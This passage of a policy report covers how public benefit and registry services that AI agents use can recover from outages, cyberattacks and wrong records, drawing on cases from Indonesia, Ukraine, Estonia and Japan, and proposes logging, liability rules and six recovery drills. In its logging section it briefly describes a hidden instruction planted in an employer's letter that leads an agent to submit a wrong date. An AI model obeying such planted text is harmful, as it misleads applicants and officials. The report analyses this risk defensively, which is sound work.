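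Bloomberg (2024) reported that immigration systems were down for days and that about a million students could not open the websites where they registered for scholarships. Immigration, event permits and government procurement were the first three services to start working again. For the rest, the communications ministry set up three zones, according to ANTARA (2024). Staff quarantined affected data in the red zone, removed malicious software and reset passwords in the blue zone, and gave agencies access only in the green zone. Without the blue zone, an agency could have restored the attackers' software along with its own data.

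Indonesia was also lucky that the attackers released the decryption key for free on 3 July, as Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* (2024) recounts. A director of Telkom, the state company whose subsidiary ran the centre, had already announced that nobody could recover the encrypted data. Engineers still had to decrypt 6,413 virtual machines, which they had expected to take 209 days. They finished on 13 August, according to VOI's *PDNS 2 Service Completely Recovers, Kominfo Prepares Strategy To Prevent Repeat Attacks*. All 42 priority services were working by 25 August, but despite the VOI headline, 560 of the 2,120 services were still down on 21 September, three months after the attack.

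On 1 July 2024, Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat announced in *Gov't Ensures Normal Operations at Temporary National Data Center* that backups were now compulsory for every agency.

### Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024 an attack took most of Ukraine's state registers offline. The justice ministry manages about 60 of them, including those for property, companies, births and marriages. Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU Cyber Security Department* attributes the attack to a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Interfax-Ukraine's *Premier says restoration of Justice Ministry registers will take one to two* reported that the prime minister told parliament on 20 December that the state had backups of every register from 18 December and expected to restore them in one to two weeks. Officials had disconnected the Diia portal as soon as they detected the attack, so it was undamaged.

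People could not buy, sell or mortgage property while Ukraine's state registers were down. Registry offices recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper, and more than 1,400 couples married in the first week, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Ukraine's state registers disrupts marriage registration, real estate deals*. Notaries could still certify wills and powers of attorney and enter them in the registers later. They could not do anything that required checking the property or company register, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *How to prepare the necessary documents* (2024).

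The ministry first reopened the registers of powers of attorney, inheritance and notarial forms. Civil registration followed on 4 January and the company register on 9 January. Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* (2025) reported that the remaining registers reopened on 20 January, 32 days after the attack.

Even then, notaries had only limited access to the property register. Chuguiv Gromada's *The functioning of the Unified and State Registers* (2025), a municipal notice, explains that enforcement officers first had to update the claims against property. Otherwise, a debtor could have sold a flat that a court had frozen during the outage, because the register did not yet show the court's order. Data exchange with the tax service and other agencies was still being restored, and the related Diia services were due to return after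 that.

The justice minister said the attack had destroyed no data, but a pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted both the databases and backups on servers in Poland. The reopening shows that usable copies survived somewhere. However, a backup from 18 December cannot contain what officials entered on the 19th, so they must have needed another source for those entries. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) advised owners to check their entries and have their title documents ready in case anything was missing.

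| | Indonesia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | At least 282 institutions | Most state registers |
| Backups | None for 98% of the data | Copies from the day before |
| First to return | Immigration, event permits, procurement | Powers of attorney, inheritance, notarial forms |
| Time taken | 66 days for the priority services; a quarter of all services still down after 93 | 32 days, with some access limited for longer |
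| What people could not do | Use immigration systems normally, register for scholarships | Trade property, register companies |

### Estonia's data embassy

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of ten important databases, including the population, land and business registers, on servers in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government. People call the site a data embassy because Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search it without Estonia's permission, although it is not a diplomatic mission.

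The arrangement protects the data if Estonia loses its own data centres to fire, a long blackout or invasion. It also protects the data from courts and police in the host country, which an ordinary contract with a foreign cloud company might not.

Keeping a copy abroad gives less protection against an attacker who has an administrator's password. If the same password opens both sites, the attacker can delete the copies in both countries, as the group that attacked Ukraine claimed to have done. The copy in Luxembourg therefore needs its own administrators and passwords, and Estonia also needs an older copy that nobody can change over a network. Estonia can restore from the data embassy only what it has copied there. Even if the Population Register were restored, Maria's agent could not act unless the mandate register was also available.

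Ukraine drew nearly the opposite lesson about where to keep backups. In April 2025 its National Security and Defense Council decided that state bodies must keep backups inside the country, though they may keep others abroad (*Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). The two policies are compatible, because a copy at home is quicker to use after an ordinary attack and a copy abroad is safer in a war.

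Officials also need to know whether an attacker changed a copy before they discovered the attack. Raieste and colleagues recommend that whoever makes an important entry sign it, and that each entry be linked to the one before. If every entry contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, changing an old entry breaks the link to the next, and anyone can find the break without trusting the register's operator. This exposes altered and missing entries, but not a false entry that an official signed.

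### Restarting a system that agents use

A register restored from a day-old backup is missing the last day's withdrawals of mandates. If people normally withdraw 100 mandates a day, about 100 agents regain authority that their principals have ended. Ukraine ran this risk with human representatives when its registers were offline. Notaries could end powers of attorney on paper during the outage, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack* reported that these changes would be added to the reopened registers within five business days. Until then, the register could show a power of attorney that the principal had already cancelled.

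The mandate register should therefore load the missing withdrawals before any service accepts a mandate. Services that download the list of withdrawn mandates every minute will have a more recent copy than the nightly backup. If the register signs each list, it can recover the withdrawals from those services and check that nobody has altered them.

A mandate Maria granted after the backup will be missing too. Her agent holds a copy with her signature and a timestamp, so the register can verify the copy and re-enter the mandate without asking her. It must load the withdrawals first, or an agent could restore a mandate she had ended.

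Maria does need to confirm her mandate if attackers might have created or changed it. An official at Ukraine's security service thought the attackers there had spent several months preparing. If people grant 2,000 mandates a day and an intruder has been in the register for 90 days, 180,000 mandates are in doubt. The register's operators could suspend any of these that allow payments or access to medical records until the principals confirm them, and let agents with narrower mandates carry on.

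Restoring an old backup also resets the counters that enforce limits. Suppose Maria's agent may spend €300 a month and has spent €250. If her bank restores a copy from before those payments, the counter shows the full €300 as available again, and the agent could spend €550 in one month. The bank has to rebuild the counter from its payment records before it gives the agent access again.

#### Letting agents back in gradually

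Random delays between retries spread out the agents' requests, but the office still has to work through everything that built up. The time it needs is:

time to clear the backlog = applications waiting ÷ (applications processed per hour − new applications per hour)

Suppose the benefits office can process 1,000 applications an hour and normally receives 800. After an 11-hour outage, 8,800 are waiting, and the office needs 44 hours to clear them. If every agent has sent its application twice, and the office processes both copies in full, it needs 88 hours. If it asks agents to hold back the half of new applications that are not urgent, it can clear the original 8,800 in about 15 hours. The office still has to process the postponed applications later, but those applicants lose nothing by waiting.

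The office should start by admitting perhaps 1% of agents and have staff compare the results with the original applications. In this example that is 88 applications, few enough to check by hand. If the restored system is misreading dates, the office has 88 mistakes to correct instead of thousands. It can then admit more agents in order of their deadlines. Agents that are only checking an application's status should wait, or they will take up capacity that people with urgent applications need.

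#### Maria's two applications

Suppose this time that the benefits register fails on the evening of 30 November. Applications first reach the independent receipt service, which records them and passes them on.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | The office backs up the benefits register |
| 22:10 | The agent submits Maria's application, but the connection breaks before a receipt comes back |
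| 22:12 | The register fails |
| 22:20 | Maria corrects the start of her leave from 1 to 10 December |
| 22:25 | The agent sends the corrected application and gets a receipt |
| 09:00 | The office restores the register from the 22:00 backup |

The restored register is missing both applications, but the receipt service has them. The office can enter them in the order they arrived if it can tell that they belong together.

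The agent should create a reference number before its first attempt and reuse it for every retry. If the service had created the number, the agent would never have learned it, because the 22:10 receipt was lost. The agent also has to save the number where it will survive a restart.

The shared number shows that the two applications belong together, but the office can't discard the later one as a copy, because it contains Maria's correction. The office should open one claim, keep 22:10 as the time of receipt, and show Maria both dates when she signs. Her mandate lets the agent submit only one application, so the office should count both messages as one submission. Otherwise it would refuse the correct version for exceeding the limit.

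A reference number does not help if Maria has also applied on paper, or if Jaan, the other parent, has applied for the same child. The office can find these cases by searching for claims with the same child and benefit, but software should not delete any of those claims automatically. Jaan may be entitled to part of the leave, so a clerk should look at both claims.

#### Extending deadlines

During the outage, employers in Ukraine could not renew the exemptions from mobilisation that some employees hold. dev.ua's *Due to a cyberattack on state registers, the Cabinet of Ministers extended* reported that the government gave every exemption valid on 19 December an automatic one-month extension, so nobody had to apply. The defence ministry had five days to update its register, since an extension is of little use if the official checking the record cannot see it.

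A benefits office should also extend deadlines automatically, because the people who most need more time may not know they can ask for it. The extension has to cover the backlog as well as the outage. If the office added only the 11 hours its system was down, the midnight deadline would move to 11:00 on 1 December, but the backlog would last until 05:00 on 3 December. Agents that the office had asked to wait would miss the new deadline.

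Maria's mandate ended at midnight, and extending the deadline does not extend it. The government could extend all mandates by law, but then agents would have authority for longer than their principals had agreed to. It would be better to give Maria enough time to grant a new mandate or submit the application herself.

### Japan's wrongly linked records

A restored register can be complete and still contain errors. In 2023 Japan discovered that officials had linked some people's records to other people's My Numbers, the 12-digit identifiers the state gives every resident. Someone who logged in to the government's portal could therefore see a stranger's health or pension information.

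Some of the mistakes happened at shared terminals in municipal offices, where residents registered bank accounts for public payments. When one person forgot to log out, the next registered their own account under the first person's number. A government summary from August 2023 listed 22 such errors in 16 municipalities by 12 June, and 940 accounts that were probably wrong. The government had found no payments to the wrong person by then. In a separate case involving a workers' compensation pension, staff had skipped the identity check, and nobody followed up when the system reported a mismatch. Someone tried to fix the error without following the manual and caused another fault.

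#### What the inspection counted

The government then inspected every category of data that people could view on the portal. Officials extracted each number with the person's name, birth date, sex and address, and compared these details with the resident register. If the details did not match, the government hid the record from the portal while staff checked documents or contacted the person. If staff could not confirm the link, they removed it.

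Digital Agency's *My Number Information full investigation Office (5th)* (2023) describes the meeting on 12 December 2023 at which the digital minister presented the results. Of 82.08 million records, 8,351 had wrong links, or about one in 10,000. The errors were unevenly spread. The Digital Agency's overview lists 1,142 among 15.71 million health insurance records and 1,186 among 56.22 million bank accounts. Subtracting these and three smaller groups in the overview leaves about 5,900 errors among some five million other records, which include disability certificates. That is more than one in 1,000, so people with disabilities may have faced a much higher risk than the national average suggests.

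Jiji Press' *保険証廃止「来秋」決定 マイナひも付け誤り1.6万件* (2023) reported 15,907 My Number linking errors, including a group of 7,553. The official inspection's count is lower by almost exactly the size of that group, so it probably leaves the group out. Anyone quoting an error rate for such a system needs to know which errors it includes.

The inspection also could not easily find mistakes in the resident register, because officials checked everything else against it. In one such case, in December 2019, staff in Nakano, a ward of Tokyo, swapped the numbers of two small children who lived in the same household and had the same birth date. A health insurer noticed the mistake nearly four years later, according to Nakano ward's report to its council (2023). The ward stopped issuing certificates for the household, corrected the national and local records, and then resumed issuing certificates.

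Japan has since told offices to ask applicants for their numbers, verify them and search for people using all four details. The organisation that runs the lookup system also changed it so that it normally returns results only for searches that include all four. The system change is a stronger safeguard than telling staff to be careful, because an official in a hurry can't skip it.

### When agents have already used a wrong record

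Most people who open the portal and find a stranger's prescriptions will realise that something is wrong. An agent might use the data every month without detecting the error. If each of Japan's 8,351 wrong links had led to five actions by agents, officials would have had about 42,000 actions to review after correcting the links. But agents could also help find errors. If Maria has given her agent access to her payslips, it could compare them with the earnings on her application and ask her about any difference.

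Suppose the tax authority has linked Maria's number to another woman's earnings, and the benefits office has used those earnings to set Maria's benefit. Correcting the link does not change the benefit. The tax authority also has to find out who received the wrong figure, and each recipient has to work out how it used the figure. EU data protection law already requires an organisation that corrects personal data to notify everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Logs that record the office, case and agent behind each query would make it practical to trace the error.

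Each office should add a correction to its records and keep the old entry, marked as wrong. If it overwrote the entry, nobody could later show that the agent had acted reasonably on the information it had. The office should also tell the other woman that Maria's agent may have seen her earnings.

Some consequences are easy to reverse and others are not.

| What happened because of the wrong record | How to correct it |
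|---|---|
| The agent prepared a form that nobody has submitted | Delete the draft and prepare it again |
| The office paid too little | Pay the difference |
| The office paid too much | Decide whether Maria has to repay it |
| The office refused the claim and the appeal deadline passed | Reopen the claim without requiring an appeal |
| The agent sent the other woman's earnings to a third company | Tell her and ask the company to delete them; nobody can undo the disclosure |

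Whether someone must repay an overpayment depends on how the error arose. In Germany, the Social Code generally protects someone who has spent the money in good faith, but not someone who caused the overpayment by giving false information deliberately or through gross negligence. If the office fetched the wrong earnings itself, Maria should not have to repay. If her agent typed them into the form, the office might argue that she is responsible for the false statement. The law is not yet settled on whether an agent can be grossly negligent on her behalf.

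### What the logs must show

If Maria's application contains the wrong start date for her leave, an investigator can find out who made the mistake by comparing the date at each point where one party passed it to another.

| Maria's instruction | Application the office received | Office's record | Where the error began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 1 December | 1 December | Maria's instruction |
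| 10 December | 1 December | 1 December | The agent |
| 10 December | 10 December | 1 December | The office |

This comparison does not require anyone to explain why the AI model chose a particular date. The model's own explanation would be weak evidence, because it may not describe what actually produced the answer.

Three parties need to keep records. Maria's app should save her instruction and any later correction. The agent's provider should save the documents the agent read, the versions of the product and model it used, and every request it sent. The office should save the request exactly as it arrived, the replies from other registers, and what its own software did. The provider needs to keep the documents because a wrong date could have come from a hidden instruction in an employer's letter, in which case the letter's writer caused the error.

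A party that might have to pay should not hold the only copy of the evidence. When the agent submits an application, the office can send Maria a signed receipt with a fingerprint of the full request, so neither side can later present a different version without the other noticing. The office can keep the fingerprint for a long time and store personal details separately under stricter access rules.

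Storage costs little, since a million applications at one megabyte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit what offices keep, but deleting logs after a year would be too soon, because the error in Nakano went unnoticed for nearly four years.

Connecting an agent to a person can be harder than comparing dates. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. The paper distinguishes thin identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which tells one lasting AI agent from another. A benefits office mostly needs thin identity, which the chain of signed mandates provides if every sub-agent signs its requests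 and the office keeps the chain after the agents have shut down.

### Who pays when the logs cannot settle it

If Maria's app saved no instruction and the provider has deleted its records, nobody can tell whether she or the agent chose the wrong date. One solution is to hold her responsible for anything submitted under her mandate, which is simple and encourages people to choose agents carefully. But Maria cannot inspect the model or make the provider keep records, and losing a benefit hurts her much more than the same loss would hurt a company or the state.

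European payment law puts the burden of proof on the party that controls the system. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A similar rule for agents could make whoever failed to keep a required record bear the loss that the record would have explained, which would give providers and offices a good reason to keep logs. If both have complete records and the cause is still unclear, the office could pay Maria and share the cost with the provider.

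Maria should still have some responsibility. If the office shows her a clear summary with the wrong leave date and she signs it, she could reasonably have caught that mistake, but not a wrong calculation that wasn't in the summary.

Product liability law offers limited help. New EU rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software and let a court presume a defect if the company does not disclose relevant evidence. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a missed benefit.

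Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. The company could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would need the company's digital certificate. This would give Maria a company to sue even if the agent had since shut down. It would not show whether the agent or the office made the mistake. A company with little money could not pay much compensation, so a government that allowed A-corps would need to require insurance.

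Few people would go to court over one month's benefit, so a compensation fund may help applicants more than a right to sue. Suppose agents submit a million applications a year, one in 1,000 goes wrong for reasons nobody can prove, and each error costs the applicant €2,000. Compensation would total €2 million, or €2 per application, which the government could collect from agent providers. The fund could pay Maria within weeks, then recover the money from the provider or the office if evidence later shows which was at fault. It would attract some false claims, so it should ask for the signed receipt and investigate people or providers with unusually frequent claims.

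## Testing whether a delegation system is ready

An office can have narrow mandates, a way to withdraw them, fallbacks and backups without knowing whether any of them work. RIA's *January in cyberspace* (2026) reports that at midnight on 1 January 2026, Estonians had trouble signing with Smart-ID, Mobile-ID and ID cards at the same time. Ambulance crews could not sign their records digitally and went back to pen and paper. An auditor who had only counted credentials would have recorded three separate ways to sign and missed that all three could be disrupted together. Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope" and recommend that governments rehearse each one on a published schedule.

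### Preparing the drills

An auditor or agency head can follow the same steps before launch and again in operation:

1. List the urgent cases, meaning people who would suffer lasting harm if the service stopped, and how long each could wait.
2. Write down a pass mark for each drill before anyone runs it.
3. Appoint a tester who does not report to the system's operators and has the power to stop the launch.
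4. Create invented applicants and test agents in the live system, marked so that no money goes out.
5. Run the drill and record the times from outside the system.
6. Fix what failed and repeat the whole drill, since a repair can break something else.
7. Run the drills again on a schedule, and after any change of model, supplier or server.

The pass mark should depend on how long people can go without the service. Raieste and colleagues suggest a tolerance of minutes for national identity and population registers, and of hours to days for taxes and benefits. South Korea has set firmer limits since the Daejeon fire. *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) reported that the government had sorted about 15,000 systems into four grades. Systems in the top grade must be restored within an hour, those in the next within 3 to 12 hours, those in the third within one to five days and those in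 the lowest within three weeks. Recovery drills are now compulsory, and the interior ministry checks compliance every year.

A system can meet its recovery target and still return too late for an applicant. A benefits register that failed on 28 November and returned on 2 December would meet a five-day recovery limit, even though Maria's deadline was 30 November. The office therefore needs a second target for how soon people can file a dated application some other way.

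A test also needs enough attempts to show that failures are rare. If n independent attempts all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 successful attempts rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but ten are still compatible with a system that fails one time in four.

### The six drills

#### Withdraw one agent

The tester gives a simple script the credentials of a test agent and has it send a harmless request every second to every server that accepts agents. The tester uses a script because a real AI agent might give up after a few refusals and never reach a server that would still let it in. The tester also schedules a form to be submitted later, passes some authority to a sub-agent, and then withdraws the mandate on the public website.

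The main measure is the time from that click until the last server refuses the agent. The tester also counts any actions that take effect afterwards, including the scheduled form. If servers download the lists every minute, the pass mark can be two minutes. Neither a register entry marked "revoked" nor a full set of delivery receipts is enough to pass, because servers may still accept the agent in either case.

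#### Withdraw every agent using one model version

Here the tester counts the affected agents that still get through, the unaffected agents that the office stops by mistake, and the users left with no other way to apply. The office can set the pass mark for the third count by deciding the smallest fault it wants to be able to act on. In the earlier example, stopping a version that got one application in 400 wrong required 95% of users to have another way to apply.

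Refusing thousands of real agents would harm their users, so the servers can instead run in shadow mode, accepting every request but logging the ones they would have refused. This tests at full scale whether the office can identify the right agents to stop. It can't show whether users would find another way to make their requests, so the office also needs volunteers whose agents it actually stops.

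The result will look better than it should if every test agent declares its model correctly. Some should declare an out-of-date model, as they would if a provider had changed the model without telling anyone. The office can find these agents only by comparing its logs with the provider's.

#### Switch off the identity service for a day

Norway's public login was down for most of a day in June 2026. Digi.no's *Offentlige tjenester var nede i nesten et døgn* (2026) reported that a network fault at a supplier began at about 13:00 on a Saturday and that the services were coming back the next morning. The fault also stopped Maskinporten, which software uses to access public services, so people and their software lost access at the same time.

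The tester measures the share of urgent cases that the office completes through a fallback before their deadlines. A demanding but fair pass mark would be a dated receipt for every urgent application and a decision or emergency payment for 95% of them within the day. The total has to include people who gave up. If 200 urgent applications normally arrive in a day, but only 100 people reach the counter and clerks help 95 of them, the office has helped less than half of the people who needed it, not 95%.

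Clerks who logged in before the drill may be able to keep working in their old sessions, so the tester should end these first. The day of the drill also matters, since the agency that runs Norway's login pointed out that the fault affected fewer people because it happened at a weekend.

#### Lose the main data centre

The tester cuts the building's network connections without an orderly shutdown, then measures how long each service takes to resume at the second site and how many minutes of entries are missing. The Korean grades can serve as pass marks, though South Korea could not yet meet them for most of its systems. Its 13 planned live second sites are due by mid-2027, but the servers for the 121 systems with copied data may not be ready until 2028.

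Testing one system at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose two engineers can restart a system in four hours, within a 12-hour limit. If a fire stops 709 systems and the agency has 20 such engineers, the last system returns after about 12 days, even if they work around the clock. The second site may also rely on something in the first building, such as a login server, so the tester has to cut every connection to the first building.

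#### Lose the model provider

An office that uses its own agents can block their access to the provider and switch to the standby model. The tester then counts the applications that the standby finishes, gets wrong, or leaves for clerks. The office can't switch off the model behind Maria's own agent, but it can refuse requests that model makes on behalf of test users and see whether their agents hand the task back in time.

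A one-hour drill proves little, because applications can wait in a queue for an hour. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted nineteen days, so the office should work out whether its clerks could keep up for that long. It should also check that the standby doesn't run in the same company's cloud as the main system or fall under the same government's export controls.

The maximum error rate allowed in testing has to depend on how many applications the system will handle. A standby model that handles 300 past cases without a serious mistake may still have a serious error rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 serious mistakes in a million applications.

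#### Restore from backup

Before the nightly backup, the tester files an application and grants a mandate. After the backup, the tester files a correction under the same reference number and withdraws the mandate. Staff then restore the backup on separate machines, add the later records from other sources, and check for all four entries. The tester measures how long this takes, how many entries are lost or duplicated, and how many withdrawn mandates are back in force. Agents should get access only after a test in which no withdrawn mandate comes back into force.

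A message that the backup job finished shows only that the job wrote a file. Comparing record totals isn't enough either, because one lost application and one duplicate leave the total unchanged.

### The requirements

The table adds shorter tests for the requirements that the six drills do not cover.

| Requirement | Test | Measure | Failure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dependency map is complete | Disconnect one component | Services that stop unexpectedly | Daejeon: 62 systems missing from the first count |
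| An agent can do less than its principal | Have a test agent try forbidden actions | Actions accepted | Norway: borrowed BankID logins used for loans |
| Registering an agent needs strong proof | Try to register one with a test person's personal details | Successful registrations | Australia: false myGov links |
| Every server refuses a withdrawn agent | Withdraw one agent | Time until the last refusal | Laboratory test: receipts sent, gateways still open |
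| The office can stop agents that share a fault | Withdraw one model version | Agents missed or wrongly stopped; users with no alternative | Estonia: weak ID-card chips |
| Systems can change certificate issuer | Replace one issuer's certificates in a test copy | Time until the last connection works | Netherlands: DigiNotar break-in |
| Urgent cases do not need the normal login | Switch off the identity service for a day | Share of urgent cases completed | Britain: attack on DWP |
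| People who fail a check still get served | Send test applicants with mismatched records | Share refused | Jharkhand: families without linked Aadhaar numbers |
| A second site can take over | Lose the main data centre | Time to restart; data lost | Daejeon: 95 days to full recovery |
| The work can continue without the usual model | Block the model provider | Errors; cases left for clerks | Fable 5: nineteen days offline |
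| Backups produce a working, current register | Restore from backup | Entries lost; duplicates; revived mandates | Indonesia: no backup for 98% of the data |
| The office can trace and correct a wrong record | Plant an error in a test record, then correct it | Recipients found; decisions corrected | Japan: wrongly linked My Numbers |

### Evidence on testing

Governments test less than they assume in their plans. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) found that response planning was among the basic controls at a low level of maturity across British departments. For years the government had relied on departments' own assessments, and used them to estimate that 25% of organisations met its minimum standards in 2022. It then asked 35 organisations to assess 72 critical systems against a common framework and had independent reviewers examine 58 of the systems. The National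 Audit Office reported that departments had largely overestimated their resilience, the weaker ones most of all. The National Cyber Security Centre offers to help departments rehearse their response plans, but few accept.

This is good evidence against letting an agency assess itself. It probably understates the problem, because departments chose which systems to submit and the exercise left out at least 228 outdated ones. But the reviewers compared systems with a framework without switching anything off, so their findings can't show whether drills shorten outages.

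The companies that issue website certificates have gone further and made an annual test compulsory. *Ballot SC-089* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, records that 29 issuers voted in favour, none voted against, and one abstained. South Korea's interior ministry voted in favour, two months before the Daejeon fire. Since 1 December 2025, every issuer has had to declare that it keeps a plan for revoking many certificates at once and tests it each year. The rule, *Mass Revocation Plans*, requires measurable triggers and target times for revoking and replacing certificates. *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, from Firefox's maker Mozilla, suggests a trigger of 100 certificates or 1% of those in use. Mozilla also requires an independent assessor to review the evidence from tests.

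The rule forbids issuers to revoke customers' working certificates as part of the test. Mozilla had earlier considered requiring such revocations in its own policy for issuers. *MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) invited comments on a proposal that issuers each year revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. Pedro Fuentes, who later endorsed the forum's ballot on behalf of the issuer OISTE, called the proposal "Harsh, but doable". If a tenth of customers could not replace a certificate in time, a sample of 30 would include at least one such customer about 96% of the time. If one in a hundred could not, the sample would miss them all 74% of the time.

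Under the forum's rule, an issuer can pass without learning whether any customer would replace a certificate in time. Getting customers to do so was the hard part after the DigiNotar break-in. The industry's rules have always required revocation within 24 hours in some cases, but *Voting Period Begins*, a notice about an earlier ballot on shortening certificate lifetimes, acknowledges that organisations have not necessarily managed certificates accordingly. Issuers also don't have to publish their plans, so outsiders can't judge whether the annual tests have made a difference.

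National exercises are common but rarely produce a figure that another country could use. Estonian law requires a nationwide crisis exercise at least every four years, according to Riigikantselei's *The LYNX 2026 (ILVES 2026)*. The 2026 exercise involved 150 organisations (Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal gives the STARTEX signal for LYNX 2026* (2026)). The published result closest to an identity drill is in bb.lv's *Paying with cards without internet* (2026), which reported that six grocery chains practised taking card payments without a network connection. This generally worked but needed small adjustments. Customers needed a physical card and a PIN, so an AI agent could not have paid this way.

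Finland holds an exercise called Taisto for hundreds of organisations, according to its National Land Survey, a participant. Suomi.fi's *Exercise Scenarios and Tasks* offers fictional incidents, such as a data breach, for staff to work through. Such exercises can reveal that two teams each expected the other to call the supplier, but not whether a standby server would start.

DWP's rehearsed shutdown is one encouraging case, but nobody knows how the week would have gone without the rehearsal. Nobody has published a comparison of outages at agencies that run drills and agencies that don't. The main argument for drills is therefore that they can find faults.

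### A scorecard for Maria's benefit service

Suppose the benefits office runs the drills before letting agents submit applications. Every figure in this scorecard is assumed.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average availability of the whole chain | At least 99% | 99.4% | Pass |
| One agent withdrawn: time until the last server refuses it | 2 minutes | 58 minutes | Fail |
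| One model version withdrawn: time until the last refusal | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | Fail |
| A day without the identity service: urgent applications with a dated receipt | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | Pass |
| Main data centre lost: time until applications can arrive again | 4 hours | 3 hours | Pass |
| Model provider lost: serious errors by the standby model | Below 1% | 0 in 100 cases | Undecided |
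| Backup restored: withdrawn mandates back in force | None | None | Pass |

The availability figure assumes that each of the six components works 99.9% of the time. Røise (2026) reported in *Uklart om BankID hadde stått på eksamen* that Norway's BankID login service did somewhat worse. It was down for 13 hours and 49 minutes in the first ten months of 2026, an availability of about 99.8%. With BankID's availability for the login, Maria's chain would be down for about 60 hours a year instead of 52, and the office would still pass.

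Both failures occur because one of the office's four servers accepts one-hour tokens without checking the list. The other three refuse a withdrawn agent within a minute. The median time is one minute and the average is about 15, so neither figure shows the 58 minutes an attacker could use on the fourth server.

The fault also improves availability, because the fourth server keeps accepting agents when the mandate register is down. A manager whose only target was availability might set up the other three servers the same way. The office should therefore never combine the results into one overall score. Each function must pass every test that protects it. Agents should only check the status of applications until the office has repaired the fourth server and repeated both withdrawal drills.

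The standby model made no errors in 100 cases, but this shows only that its error rate is probably below 3%, so the office should test it on at least 200 more.

### Live drills and limited pilots

Testing on a live service can hurt the people the test is meant to protect. Suppose 10,000 people apply on a normal day, a fifth of them need urgent help, and the fallback fails for 5% of that group. Switching off the identity service for everyone that day would harm about 100 people. A drill on a random 1% of applicants would harm about one, whom the office could find and compensate the same day. The smaller drill can't show whether the telephone lines could handle the calls from a full outage, so the office should test their capacity separately with simulated calls.

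A drill can also cause a real outage. The fire in Daejeon began during work meant to make the building safer. Before each drill, the office should name someone who can stop it and should check that the normal service will switch back on.

Estonia can test its public warning system on everyone because a test message does little harm. Valga's *Nationwide hazard warning test to take place on 18 March 2026* (2026) announced three test dates for the year and said a text message would warn people on the day. A published date is less suitable for an identity drill, since criminals could plan to exploit the weaker checks and staff could prepare to perform better than usual. The office could announce only the month and publish the results afterwards.

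Using a fallback regularly can replace some drills. Raieste and colleagues want fallbacks to carry real traffic routinely. If the benefits office sent 1% of its 10,000 daily applications through the paper route, and each took ten minutes to enter, the office would need two or three clerks. It would also find out within days if the route stopped working, and the clerks would already know the job if the main system failed.

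A limited pilot reduces the harm from faults that drills missed. In its 2026 review of digital identity, the National Audit Office advised governments to set clear criteria for success and understand how systems fit together before investing heavily. Estonia's Aruait project follows much of this advice. The Estonian Information System Authority plans to test one complete service process, including permission checks and evidence of what the agent did. Its principles also require that withdrawing a permission prevents further actions. The published plan does not mention testing an outage or a mass withdrawal of permissions, and the pilot would be a low-risk place to try both.

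Pilots can miss faults. A fault that affects one application in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a pilot of 1,000 applications. Volunteers also tend to have tidy records and another way to apply, so the office should recruit people whose names differ between registers and people who have failed identity checks before.

The office can use the 3/n rule to decide how fast to expand. If a pilot handles n applications without a serious error, the error rate is probably below 3/n, and a stage ten times as large should produce no more than about 30 serious errors. Before each expansion, the office should ask whether its staff could find and correct 30 such errors in time. If they couldn't, it should expand more slowly.
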